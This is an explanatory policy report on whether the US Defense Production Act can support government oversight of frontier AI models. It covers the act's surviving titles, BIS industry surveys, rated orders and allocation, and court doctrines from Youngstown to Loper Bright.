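# The Defense Production Act as a legal basis for overseeing frontier AI

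## The Defense Production Act and the powers it gives a president

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 US law that lets the president direct and support private industry for national defense. Congress passed it less than three months after North Korea invaded South Korea, so that the armed forces could get supplies quickly. Later presidents used it for pipelines, armored vehicles, ventilators and baby formula. Under a sunset clause, most of its powers expire on a set date unless Congress extends them.

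In October 2023 President Joe Biden used the act to impose the first US requirement that AI developers report to the government about their most capable models, known as frontier models. In 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, threatened to use the act to obtain a model from the AI company Anthropic on the Pentagon's terms.

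The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called it "quite a stretch" to use the act to secure "safe, reliable, and effective" AI when neither the industry nor Congress had agreed on what those words mean. The group also doubted that models could pose the risks the order cited, noting that a $5 million prize for a model as good as a Math Olympiad gold medalist was still on offer. That doubt looks weaker now that AFP has reported, in July 2026, that two Chinese companies' systems scored 100 percent on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, but the objection about legal fit does not depend on how good the models are.

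Oversight of AI here means government power to test models and to learn about, set conditions on or stop their development and release. Basing it on a defense supply law raises two questions. Does the law pull oversight toward military integration (bringing models and their developers into military supply and use) at the expense of safety? And how long can oversight last when it depends on a president's orders under a statute that expires?

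### The three parts still in force

The Hudson Institute's 2025 study *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* lists seven titles in the original 1950 act. Four let the government requisition property, fix prices and wages, force settlements in labor disputes, and restrict consumer and real estate credit. Congress let those four expire in 1953, so only Titles I, III and VII remain.

Title I covers priorities and allocations. It lets the government place a rated order, which a company must generally accept and fill ahead of its other customers' orders. The government can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities by controlling how companies distribute or use them. In 2007, when roadside bombs were killing American troops in Iraq, Secretary of Defense Robert Gates assigned a special rating to contracts for mine-resistant vehicles, which gave their builders priority in buying steel.

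Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to companies that will expand production of something needed for defense. In 2023 the Pentagon used it to give three companies about $96 million to make printed circuit boards and related microelectronics in the United States.

Title VII contains definitions and a mix of other powers, two of which matter for AI. Section 705 lets the government compel companies to provide information, often through a questionnaire called an industrial base survey. In 2011, amid worry about Chinese cyber-espionage, President Barack Obama used it to make telecom companies disclose the foreign-made hardware and software on their networks. Section 708 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits.

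Of the three titles, only the last lets the government require information from a company without requiring anything else. The 2011 telecom survey is the closest precedent for the AI reporting duty because in both cases officials asked companies what they had built or installed and ordered no goods.

### What counts as national defense

A president may use Title I when he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and the other titles rely on the same phrase. The scope of these powers therefore depends heavily on how Title VII defines national defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the term means programs for military and energy production or construction, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and aid to foreign countries for their militaries or critical infrastructure, as well as "any directly related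 activity". A second sentence of the definition adds emergency preparedness work under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration".

Congress built this list in stages. The 1950 text covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission, operations under a military aid law, and any other department "directly or indirectly concerned with the national defense", which is nearly circular. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, Congress replaced that definition in 1953 with one that named construction, stockpiling and military aid, and added space in 1970. Hudson Institute describes the original definition as quite clear, but the wording it quotes in support includes space, so that wording dates from 1970 or later.

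The act's definition of national defense once covered atomic energy but no other kind. In response to the oil shocks, Congress tied energy security to defense in 1980, and by 1992 the definition covered energy production of every kind. In 1994 Congress added emergency preparedness, which let presidents use the act to respond to hurricanes and earthquakes. Congress added critical infrastructure in 2003, after the attacks of September 11, and homeland security in 2009.

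The 2003 addition of critical infrastructure matters most for AI because of how the statute defines the term. Under the U.S. Code, it includes systems and assets "whether physical or cyber-based" whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, including economic security and public health or safety. Another definition says a "critical technology" includes anything the president designates as essential to national defense. These definitions give a president a textual basis for bringing AI under the act. But they do not make a product's safety a defense matter in itself, so the case for acting has to connect the product to a power grid, a hospital system, a weapon or something else the act covers.

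### How far presidents have stretched it

The pandemic was the first large test of the act in recent years. The act's definition of national defense does not explicitly mention public health emergencies, but Donald Trump in his first term and then Biden used the act to prioritize vaccine contracts and pay for more medical supplies. Congress supported this use with $10 billion in 2021. A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would add public health emergencies to the definition.

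In 2022 Biden authorized the Department of Energy to use Title III to expand domestic production of solar panels, transformers and other parts for the electric grid. Republicans objected, and Representative Dan Meuser said that Congress needed to "put the 'D' back in 'DPA'". But the declaration of policy in the U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act* supported Biden. It calls for adding to domestic energy supplies through solar, geothermal, wind and biomass "to the maximum extent possible". The law professor Dan Farber discussed this policy in an October 2026 post, *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, and added that a truly socialist president would do well to read the act with care.

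Trump's second administration used the same title for fossil fuels. In April 2026 the president determined that national defense depended on the pipelines, processing plants and storage sites that handle natural gas, and on the capacity to liquefy it. An October 22 memorandum made the same determination for petroleum, from exploration to refining. It authorizes the Secretary of Defense to use purchases and financial tools but names no projects, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). The administration said the move would lower fuel prices, but the experts in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) were skeptical. On the day of the memorandum, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that money under the act was going to projects Republicans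 favored, most recently a pipeline to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

Solar panels and oil refineries both count as energy production, so the definition does nothing to choose between them. The president chooses.

Title III does limit the president's powers. Before offering purchases or subsidies under section 303, the president must personally determine that certain conditions hold, and the government must notify Congress. Spending more than $50 million on a single shortfall in the industrial base requires an act of Congress. But a president may waive these requirements in a national emergency, or to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense, and the Congressional Research Service finds that presidents do so with some regularity. Biden waived them in February 2023, and Trump did so in each of the April 2026 energy determinations.

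Funding under the act has also grown. Congress put about $952 million into the act's fund from fiscal 2010 through 2019. Since fiscal 2020 it has provided at least $13.1 billion for activities under the act, and the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone. Some of the new spending takes unfamiliar forms. In July 2025 the rare-earth mining company MP Materials announced that the Department of Defense would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which put the department in line to become its largest shareholder. The company's filings cited section 303 as the authority, although that section does not mention buying shares. The House bill would allow such purchases within limits and bar any that leave the government with 15 percent or more of a company.

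### The quarrel over breadth

The libertarian Cato Institute sees this record as evidence against the act. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) argues that the act began as a way to mobilize industry for war and has become a general-purpose tool with which presidents of both parties subsidize favored industries under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". The R Street Institute's *What's the Defense Production Act and Why Do We Care?* similarly criticizes the act's "expansive and ambiguous authority", which it says politicians turn to before looking at why something is scarce.

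*Economic Security Is National Security*, a 2025 essay in American Affairs, gives the best reply to calls to narrow the act, arguing that it was never narrow. Truman asked Congress for price controls, credit controls and power over scarce materials in 1949, before the Korean War. That bill failed, and his aides reworked it into the act of 1950. On this account, the law treated a stable civilian economy as part of national defense from the start. Presidents used it for oil supply in the 1950s, for the Trans-Alaska pipeline in 1974 and for natural gas in the California energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. Limiting it to weapons would weaken it at a time when rival states use tariffs, export controls and supply chains against each other.

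The American Affairs essay seems right about the act's origins, but the history helps present-day presidents less than it suggests. In 1950 Congress granted the sweeping civilian powers openly, in titles of their own, and took most of them back within three years. It revived price controls by statute in 1970 and removed them in 1974. Presidents who now apply the act to baby formula or solar panels rely on the remaining titles and the act's definition of national defense. Grabow's phrase omits that Congress expanded this definition by voting to add emergency preparedness, critical infrastructure and homeland security. Presidents then used the broader definition.

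Neither side of this dispute discusses how it affects AI developers. If Congress put the "D" back in the sense Meuser meant, a duty to report on the dangers a model poses to the public would lose much of its legal basis, while an order to supply the Pentagon with that model would keep all of it.

### Who holds the powers

The act gives nearly all its powers to the president. President Obama's *Executive Order 13603* (2012) delegates them to federal departments. *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), by the law firm Covington, calls the order the government's "operating manual" for the act. The order's definition of national defense only repeats the words Congress had enacted by 2009, though Hudson Institute credits the order with widening the definition.

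| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Title I, food and farm supplies | Agriculture |
| Title I, energy | Energy and, since September 2026, Interior |
| Title I, health resources | Health and Human Services |
| Title I, civil transportation | Transportation |
| Title I, water | Defense |
| Title I, everything else | Commerce |
| Title III, loans, purchases and subsidies | Any agency that buys for national defense; Defense manages the fund |
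| Section 705, compelled information | Each department, for the powers it holds |
| Studies of the industrial base | Commerce, with Defense and Homeland Security |

The order does not list software and computing services separately, so they fall to Commerce under "all other materials, services, and facilities". Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the industrial base surveys and most of the system of rated orders. The order gives the Pentagon Title I authority over water.

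The Pentagon still has a role. The order has each department authorize others to place priority ratings in its field, but a program qualifies for ratings only if it has a written determination that it is necessary or appropriate for national defense. The Secretary of Defense makes that determination for military programs, Energy and Interior for energy programs, and Homeland Security for all others. If a rated order to an AI company supported a military program, the Pentagon would decide whether the program qualifies, and Commerce's rules would govern the order. A civilian AI program outside energy would need a determination from Homeland Security.

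Presidents can change which agencies hold these powers without Congress, so the agency that holds the AI powers this year may not hold them next year. Trump amended the order twice in 2026, in March and September. The September change, the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), lets Interior and Energy use the energy powers independently of each other and sends their disputes to the National Energy Dominance Council. In July, he gave Commerce authority to restrict exports of critical minerals recoverable from scrap, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delegates Defense Production Act Authority* (2026).

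### What a court would ask

An agency has only the powers that Congress or the Constitution gives it, so a company that objects to an order under the act can argue that Congress never authorized the order. Two Supreme Court developments have strengthened that argument. *Is Mobilization a Major Question?* (Ward, 2025), by a Pentagon official who works on the industrial base, explains how each affects the act.

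Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reading of a statute if it was reasonable, a practice known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Commerce's rules for rated orders rest on its reading of the act, and Ward thinks only a lawsuit can show whether that reading is correct.

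The other development is the major questions doctrine, which the Court named in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. When an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political weight, it must show that Congress clearly authorized that power, and broad wording is not enough. The Court has used this reasoning against a federal eviction moratorium, a workplace rule on COVID-19 vaccination or testing, greenhouse gas limits, and the cancellation of student debt. In the student debt case, it called the economic and political significance of a program costing $469 billion to $519 billion "staggering" and noted that the amount was ten times one it had already found sufficient to apply the doctrine. The Court has not defined "major" or "clear". Ward infers a rough threshold of $50 billion but admits that this oversimplifies.

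The DPA uses the kind of broad wording that courts distrust under the major questions doctrine, and almost no case law shows where its limits lie. The case usually cited is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Court refused to let Truman seize steel mills to head off a strike. Kristen Eichensehr, a law professor whom Ward cites, expects courts to keep giving weight to the executive's views on foreign relations and national security. Ward is less confident that judges would treat a multibillion-dollar compulsory order against an American company as a question of that kind. A reporting duty on a few AI developers costs far less than the student debt program did, but a government that defends it as a safety measure will have more trouble claiming the deference courts give on military and diplomatic matters.

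## Compulsory industry surveys and how they work

The AI reporting duty rested on section 705, which the government had long used to question other industries. According to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* for recipients of its chip surveys, the bureau has conducted more than 60 assessments and 150 surveys since 1986, on subjects such as rocket propulsion, healthcare products and strategic materials. BIS worked from the same regulations when it turned to AI developers.

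### What section 705 allows

Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president may also inspect the books, premises and property of people and companies, take their sworn testimony, and require them to keep records and file reports. These powers last while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", though a note in the Code also applies the act's sunset clause to section 705 itself.

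Each demand must be necessary or appropriate, in the president's judgment, to administer or enforce the act. It was unclear whether a survey of a whole industry met that test until 2003, when Congress added a sentence that lets the government collect information for studies of how well US industry can support national defense. BIS had already been running surveys for 17 years, so the amendment confirmed an existing practice. The 2003 sentence easily covers a question about how much computing power an AI developer owns, but it covers a question about the harm the developer's model could do to the public only if the government can connect that harm to national defense.

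Before the government uses this power, Congress requires that a competent authority define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and that officials be assured that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. Neither condition requires any sign of wrongdoing or danger, so officials can question an industry before anything has gone wrong.

The secrecy rule covers information that the president deems confidential or that a company asks the government to treat as confidential. Officials may release it only if the president finds that keeping it secret would harm the national defense. Danger to the public is not a separate ground for release. The text does not make clear how freely agencies may share survey answers with each other. In 1953 Congress barred officials from passing information gathered by the Korean War price-control office to most other agencies.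 It repealed that clause in 1992, and the remaining text does not mention other agencies.

Anyone who willfully refuses a demand faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. An official who willfully discloses confidential answers faces the same maximum penalty. Congress last raised the fine for refusal in 1992, from $1,000, and the debate over renewing the act includes a proposal to raise it again.

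### One survey from start to finish

BIS set out its survey procedures in 2015, in regulations at 15 CFR part 702. The draft received two public comments, one calling the act outdated and the other dealing mostly with insurance law. Neither led BIS to change the text. BIS's 2022 survey of the US microelectronics industry shows how the procedures work in practice.

According to BIS's *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015), surveys begin with requests from government agencies, often military ones. The Navy's surface warfare center at Crane, for example, worked with BIS on the *Bare Printed Circuit Board Manufacturers Survey*. For microelectronics, Congress made the request in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021. It told the Secretary of Commerce to assess the industry using section 705 and to cover 12 topics, including companies' costs,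 supply chains, subsidies and dealings with the Chinese government.

BIS then spent more than a year and a half preparing the questions. BIS's *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023) describes two public requests for comment in 2021, advice from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and input from three trade associations. Surveys also go to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal paperwork. This review has legal force because the government cannot penalize a company for ignoring a questionnaire that needs a valid OMB control number but lacks one.

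BIS and the requesting agency choose recipients based on how likely they are to have relevant information. Recipients can include companies several steps down the supply chain, universities, nonprofits and government agencies. In October 2022, the microelectronics questionnaire went to about 200 organizations that design, make or distribute chips in the United States. These organizations accounted for nearly all chip sales in the country and more than 60 percent of sales worldwide.

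The questionnaire covered facilities, products, suppliers, customers, workforce, finances, joint ventures and competition. Companies that receive BIS's chip surveys have 30 days to reply, and BIS estimates that a reply takes 12 to 16 hours of work. BIS treats a reply as noncompliant if it gives only totals where BIS asked for specifics. A nondisclosure agreement with a customer or supplier does not excuse a company from answering, because the duty under the act overrides private contracts. Companies can ask for more than one extension, usually of two weeks at most, and BIS sends back incomplete answers, so in practice collection takes longer than 30 days. BIS finished collecting the microelectronics data in May 2023, seven months after it sent the questionnaire.

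BIS may excuse an organization from a survey if it has no physical presence in the United States, has no connection with the subject, closed more than a year earlier, or has been in business for less than a year. It may also excuse an organization for which replying would be impractical. These exemptions are sensible for a survey of chipmakers, but in a survey of AI developers they could excuse a foreign laboratory with no US office, or a new company that had raised enough money to train a large model in its first year.

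If a company does not answer a survey, BIS can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order a reply, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. The government can also prosecute a willful refusal, for which the penalties include a $10,000 fine and prison. The fine would be small for a company like Intel, which had $63.1 billion in revenue in 2022. A large company has better reason to comply because an executive could go to prison or the court could impose contempt penalties, which section 705 does not cap.

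In December 2023 BIS published its findings in aggregate. It estimated that the United States carried out 27 percent of the world's chip design and 12 percent of the main manufacturing stage, but less than 2 percent of final assembly, testing and packaging. Respondents named 78 chemicals they worried about obtaining. BIS recommended permanent tax incentives for chip plants, stronger stockpiles, more visas for skilled workers and action against Chinese subsidies. These recommendations were all for the government to carry out and imposed no duty on the companies that had answered.

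The public cannot see any company's individual answers. BIS has told companies it surveys that even the fact of their participation is exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. This secrecy makes companies more willing to be candid about costs and weak points, and BIS also promises that their answers will not affect their eligibility for government funding. After a survey of the space industry, BIS sent more than 1,300 respondents information on government programs for exporting, financing and other needs. But because the answers are secret, outsiders cannot check whether BIS interpreted them correctly, which matters more when a survey covers a product's dangers than when it covers the supply of sulfuric acid.

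### What companies did not know

One survey can lead to another. According to BIS, after the 2023 report the Secretary of Commerce asked for a study of mature-node chips, which are made with older processes and used in cars, medical devices and weapons. Officials feared that subsidized Chinese plants would flood the market. In January 2024 BIS surveyed 22 chip suppliers, as well as companies that build chips into their products. The 97 chip users that provided data had nearly $3 trillion in combined annual revenue.

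The main finding of BIS's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* was that about 44 percent of the companies using chips could not tell whether their products contained any from Chinese-owned foundries, the plants that make chips under contract. 38 percent knew that their products did, and 17 percent knew that they did not. Chinese foundries supplied an estimated 2.8 percent of the chips by number and 1.3 percent by value, but their chips probably appeared in at least two-thirds of the products.

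Those estimates are less reliable than the precise percentages suggest. Only about a third of respondents had "full" or "fairly high" confidence in what they knew about the chips in their products. Three large companies accounted for 80 percent of the estimated use of Chinese-made chips, so errors in their answers would shift the total. BIS had also told companies not to ask their suppliers for missing data, to limit the burden.

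The same limit would apply to AI. A compulsory survey can only collect what a company already knows, so a developer that has never tested whether its model can help someone make a pathogen would have no result to hand over. The survey could reveal that no test was done, as the chip survey revealed missing records, but the government would need a separate power to require the test.

BIS published the report in December 2024, eleven months after sending the survey. BIS (2024) said the findings would inform future action on Chinese overcapacity and on companies' limited knowledge of their own supply chains. Congress had already passed a separate law that bars federal agencies, starting in December 2027, from buying products containing chips from certain Chinese companies. The survey found that most products in defense supply chains probably contained at least one Chinese-made chip, and officials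 could use the findings to judge how hard it would be for companies to comply with that law.

Eleven months is quick for federal policy but slow for frontier AI, since a developer can release several models in that time. The surveys needed no new statute, but each chip survey was a one-time collection. BIS proposed a separate rule when it wanted regular reports from AI developers.

### The 2026 survey of additive manufacturing

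On November 16, 2026, the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 organizations involved in additive manufacturing (3D printing). The armed forces want to print spare parts close to where they need them, and to replace parts that nobody makes any more. Qualifying a printed part for military use is difficult, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026), which relays the Pentagon's announcement. A manufacturer must get approval for the raw material, the machine's calibration, the software and the shape of the finished part all at once. Testing can take years, and the cost falls hardest on small suppliers.

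The survey asks manufacturers, printer and material producers, and service companies about their capital spending, how heavily they use their machines, their supplies of metal powder and other materials, and how they integrate software. The Pentagon plans to use the answers to shape its purchasing policies, develop common qualification standards for the military departments, and decide where to invest. The two departments will then write a joint strategy from the aggregated results.

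Of the three surveys, this one comes closest to covering safety, because qualification is how the armed forces establish that a part will not fail in an aircraft or a ship. But officials are conducting it to make approval cheaper and faster, and Under Secretary Michael Duffey said the work would "shorten certification timelines". That goal may be reasonable if the departments repeat each other's tests, since common standards could end the repetition without making the requirements less strict. The survey's announced topics are better suited to finding delays than to finding parts that passed but should have failed.

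The standards will not come from section 705 either, because it contains no power to order a change in a product or to delay its release. The Pentagon can impose them on suppliers because it buys the parts and can refuse any that do not qualify. Under the same arrangement for AI, the government could set conditions on the models it buys, but a company that sold only to the public could answer every survey question without changing its models.

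### The power to inspect

Inspection could make up for some of these weaknesses, since an inspector can look for records that a company left out of its answers. The opening section of part 702 repeats the statute's power to inspect records, premises and property and to take sworn testimony, but the rest of the part sets no procedure for using it. It has no rules on how much notice a company gets, what training inspectors need, or how they should protect trade secrets on site. The remedies cover companies that fail to answer or answer incompletely. To ensure accuracy, BIS relies mainly on a company official to certify that the answers are complete and correct, and on its own staff to query them.

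BIS's 2015 rule, its guidance to companies and its accounts of the two chip surveys do not describe any inspections. In the microelectronics survey, BIS supplemented companies' answers with public data on 500 of the world's largest chip companies. Officials may still have used their inspection power, especially to enforce other parts of the act, but an agency that wanted to inspect an AI developer would find no routine to follow in part 702.

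The scope of inspection is also a legal question. Reading a developer's records of its own safety tests fits the words "books, records, and other writings", but running new tests on the model is harder to justify under the statute. The government would have to argue that a model is "property" and that testing it is a way of inspecting it, and a judge would now decide that without Chevron deference.

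## Priority orders and allocation, from the Korean War to 2026

Rated orders under Title I are routine, unlike the occasional surveys under section 705. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Introduction to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2024), a training course for contractors, the Pentagon puts priority ratings on about 400,000 contracts a year. Contractors pass those ratings on to their own suppliers in roughly 400,000 more orders. The ratings do not require an emergency, although a House bill would limit Title I to declared emergencies.

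Both Title I powers come from section 101 of the act, which appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Priority in contracts and orders*. The priority power applies to any company that the president finds capable of doing the work, but not to employment contracts. The government could therefore order computing time from an AI company but could not order an engineer to work there.

Commerce's rules for using these powers, at 15 CFR part 700, form the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) amended them, effective August 2024.

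### How a rated order works

A rated order must include a priority rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature, and a statement certifying it for national defense use. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, "as soon as possible" does not count as a delivery date. An order missing any of these elements has no priority, and the company receiving it should ask the buyer for a complete one.

The rating consists of the letters DO or DX and a program symbol. DO orders go ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders go ahead of both. The symbol identifies an approved defense program and doesn't affect priority. A radar contract, for example, might be rated DO-A7, where A7 stands for defense electronics. As of late 2024, only the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary approved DX ratings. In 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave one to mine-resistant vehicles. BIS can also issue a directive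 to a particular company, and a directive overrides even DX orders.

A company in the United States must accept a rated order for anything it normally supplies, and it may not charge more or set different terms than it does for comparable customers. If it cannot deliver by the date on the order, it must turn down that date and offer to accept the order for the earliest date it can meet. A backlog of earlier rated orders of equal or higher rank is a valid reason for turning down the date, but a backlog of unrated work is not.

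The rules also let a company refuse an order outright on a few grounds, provided it treats its customers alike:

- The buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The company does not supply the item or perform the service.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of production that it sold, whichever is greater.
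- The buyer, if it is not the US government, makes the item itself.
- Filling the order would violate another order that Commerce has issued under the act.

The grounds for rejecting an order that concern regular terms and items a company does not supply would matter most if officials tried to use Title I to change an AI model's terms of use, as the Pentagon threatened to do to Anthropic in 2026. For computing power, the exception for a company's own use matters more, because some AI developers run their own chips and rent none out.

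The company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and it must give its reasons in writing if it refuses. In an emergency the buyer can set a shorter deadline, with a minimum of six hours if a disaster has already struck or 12 hours if an official is preparing for an imminent one.

A company that accepts a priority order must schedule its work to meet the delivery date, but it has to delay other customers only if it cannot otherwise deliver on time. When two orders of equal rank conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first. If the dates match, the order received first takes precedence.

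The company must then put the same rating on its own orders for parts and services. A manufacturer with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system has to use DO-A3 when it buys the chips, and the chip supplier must do the same with its own suppliers. Small purchases don't need a rating if the goods will arrive on time without one. The rules apply only to companies located in the United States, whoever owns them, so they cover a foreign company's plant in Ohio but not an American company's plant in Malaysia. This limits what a rated order could do about a shortage of AI chips, most of which come from factories in Taiwan. The government could have its orders for chips already in the United States filled first, but it could not order a Taiwanese factory to make more.

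Section 707 of the act protects a company from breach-of-contract claims by customers whose orders it delays to fill a priority order. Nobody is liable for damages or penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. But a willful violation carries the same maximum fine and prison term as refusing a survey. A company that doubts an order is lawful therefore has good reason to fill it anyway, and the customer bears the loss.

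### Allocation

Rated orders work through ordinary purchases, but an allocation order does not need one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions* provides for three forms:

- A set-aside makes a company reserve materials or capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived.
- A directive makes a company do something or stop doing it. Commerce can tell a company to cut production of an item, stop using a material, or move a facility from one purpose to another.
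- An allotment sets the most that anyone may use for a particular purpose.

Commerce may allocate only when rated orders cannot meet defense needs, or when relying on them would severely disrupt the civilian economy for a long time. It must first write a plan that describes the supply problem, lists the companies and goods involved, sets start and end dates, and estimates the effect on the civilian market. It must spread the burden fairly among suppliers and may not ration goods at the retail level. Unlike the rules for rated orders, the allocation rules don't list grounds for refusal. A company that cannot comply in full must say so immediately and comply as far as it can.

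Section 101(b) bars the government from using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the president finds both that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting normal civilian distribution enough to cause "appreciable hardship". Under Commerce's rules, the Secretary of Commerce writes the finding and submits it for the president's approval through the president's national security and homeland security advisers.

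The statute requires these findings only for control of the general civilian market, so the Pentagon can issue hundreds of thousands of ratings a year without making any. The Congressional Research Service describes the requirement more broadly, as a condition for every use of Title I.

The wording also leaves a gap that could matter for cloud computing. In 1991 Congress extended the allocation power to services, but the clause on findings still mentions only a "material". Chips are plainly materials, but rented computing time looks more like a service, so an administration could argue that it may control who gets that time without making the findings. A cloud company could answer that the act defines materials to include services that go with their use, and no court has settled the question.

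### Metals, steel and the Supreme Court

The Korean War showed why the government might need allocation as well as priorities. President Truman used the act lightly at first. According to *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, by the Army War College historian Bell, he took decisive action only after China entered the war in late November 1950. He then put Charles E. Wilson, the head of General Electric, in charge of a new Office of Defense Mobilization with authority over 19 agencies.

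One of those agencies, the National Production Authority, had already begun to restrict civilian use of metals. Time (1950) reported that the agency cut non-defense use of copper by 15 percent for January and February 1951 and by 20 percent for March. It also cut civilian use of zinc by 20 percent and nickel by 35 percent for the quarter. Carmakers expected the copper order alone to reduce their output by 10 percent, because they had no practical substitute for copper in radiators.

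These cuts were not enough. Shortages of copper, nickel, steel and aluminum slowed civilian and military production through 1951, according to War on the Rocks, and the government had to draw on its stockpile of tungsten, which was used in armor-piercing ammunition. According to *Red gold*, a history of the copper program (Dorn 2024), planners had hoped to avoid disruptive controls, but the shortages all but forced them to adopt the Controlled Materials Plan. Starting in July 1951, officials divided each quarter's expected supply of steel, copper and aluminum among government programs, which distributed their shares to contractors.

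Ratings determine which orders suppliers fill first, but they don't increase the supply of metal. Once defense orders exceed that supply, a rating no longer guarantees delivery, and someone has to decide how much each program gets. The same would be true of AI chips if several agencies placed rated orders for more computing power than cloud companies had.

Steel was one of the industries under these controls. In 1952 the steelworkers' union and the companies could not agree on wages, and federal price officials would not approve the price increase the companies wanted in return for a raise. On April 8, hours before a strike was due to begin, Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills.

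Truman claimed the authority to seize the mills as president and commander in chief, not under the act. Title II, which was then in force, allowed the government to requisition property for defense, but his lawyers argued that its procedures were too slow for the crisis. On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the power to seize the mills had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and came from neither. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, which had already set out procedures for taking property. The workers walked out, and the strike lasted 53 days.

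*Youngstown* therefore limits a president who goes around the act, but it does not settle how far the act itself reaches. The ruling has a stronger practical effect now than in 1952, because Congress let Title II expire in 1953. A rated order leaves a company under its owners' control, and the buyer pays for what the company delivers. What remains of the act gives the government no power to take over an AI developer.

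In 1953 Congress also set the present limit on controlling the civilian market. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, it kept the priority and allocation powers for defense production but generally ended their use on civilian goods, except in the hardship cases that section 101(b) describes.

### Routine orders and Agent Orange

Rated orders continued after the controls ended. Bell writes that the government used the act during the oil shortages of the 1970s to make oil companies supply the armed forces before civilian customers.

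In the 1960s the government used rated orders under the act to obtain Agent Orange, a herbicide that US forces sprayed over Vietnam. The military specified the formula. The herbicide contained dioxin, a toxic by-product of manufacturing, and veterans who blamed it for their illnesses sued the manufacturers, which settled for $180 million in 1984. Two of the manufacturers, Hercules and Thompson, then asked the government to reimburse them because it had compelled them to make the herbicide. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), holding that section 707 gives a company a defense against liability but does not oblige the government to reimburse a company that ends up paying anyway.

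The companies had met their deadlines and followed the military's specifications, which was all the orders required. An AI developer that supplied a model under a rated order could similarly raise section 707 as a defense if the model did harm, but it could not count on the government to cover its losses.

### The pandemic

In March 2020 President Trump found in Executive Order 13909 that ventilators and protective equipment met the conditions in section 101(b). He gave the Secretary of Health and Human Services the Title I powers over medical supplies for the pandemic and allowed the Secretary to add other items to the list. Because the president had already made the findings, the department could control civilian distribution as well as place rated orders.

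On March 27 Trump directed the department to use the act to obtain ventilators from General Motors. On April 8 the department announced a contract for 30,000 of them at a price of $489.4 million, with delivery by the end of August. General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with a small manufacturer, Ventec Life Systems, when Trump issued the directive, so it is hard to tell how many the company would have built without the act. The contract did guarantee the government a quantity, a price and a schedule.

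The vaccine program used priority ratings with less publicity. Officials put them on vaccine contracts in 2020 to secure materials and factory time. In February 2021 the Biden administration used the same power to speed delivery of filling pumps and filtration equipment to Pfizer.

Vaccine orders under the act also left some other patients short of medicine. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for thyroid eye disease, because the contractor that filled its vials had to make room for those orders. The shortage lasted into the following spring. Officials had ranked vaccine orders first, and Tepezza shared a production line with them. They had not judged that patients with thyroid eye disease mattered less.

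In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued an allocation order covering exports of respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves. Customs officers held shipments at the border while FEMA decided whether to allow the export, buy the goods through a rated order, or send them back for sale in the United States. The order exempted some manufacturers with existing export contracts if they had sold at least 80 percent of their US production of the item domestically over the previous year. FEMA extended the order into 2021.

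FEMA considered, among other things, humanitarian needs abroad, relations with other countries, and the quantity and quality of the goods. Quality was the nearest thing to a safety question in these orders, but FEMA assessed it only to decide whether a shipment was worth keeping, so poor masks were, if anything, more likely to be released.

### The energy powers in 2026

Section 101(c), which Congress added in 1975, gives the president a separate power to place priority orders and allocate goods to "maximize domestic energy supplies". To use it, the president must find that the goods or services are scarce, critical and essential to producing, moving or conserving energy, and that the work cannot reasonably be done without the power. Congress also provided that section 101(c) would remain in force even if the rest of the act expired.

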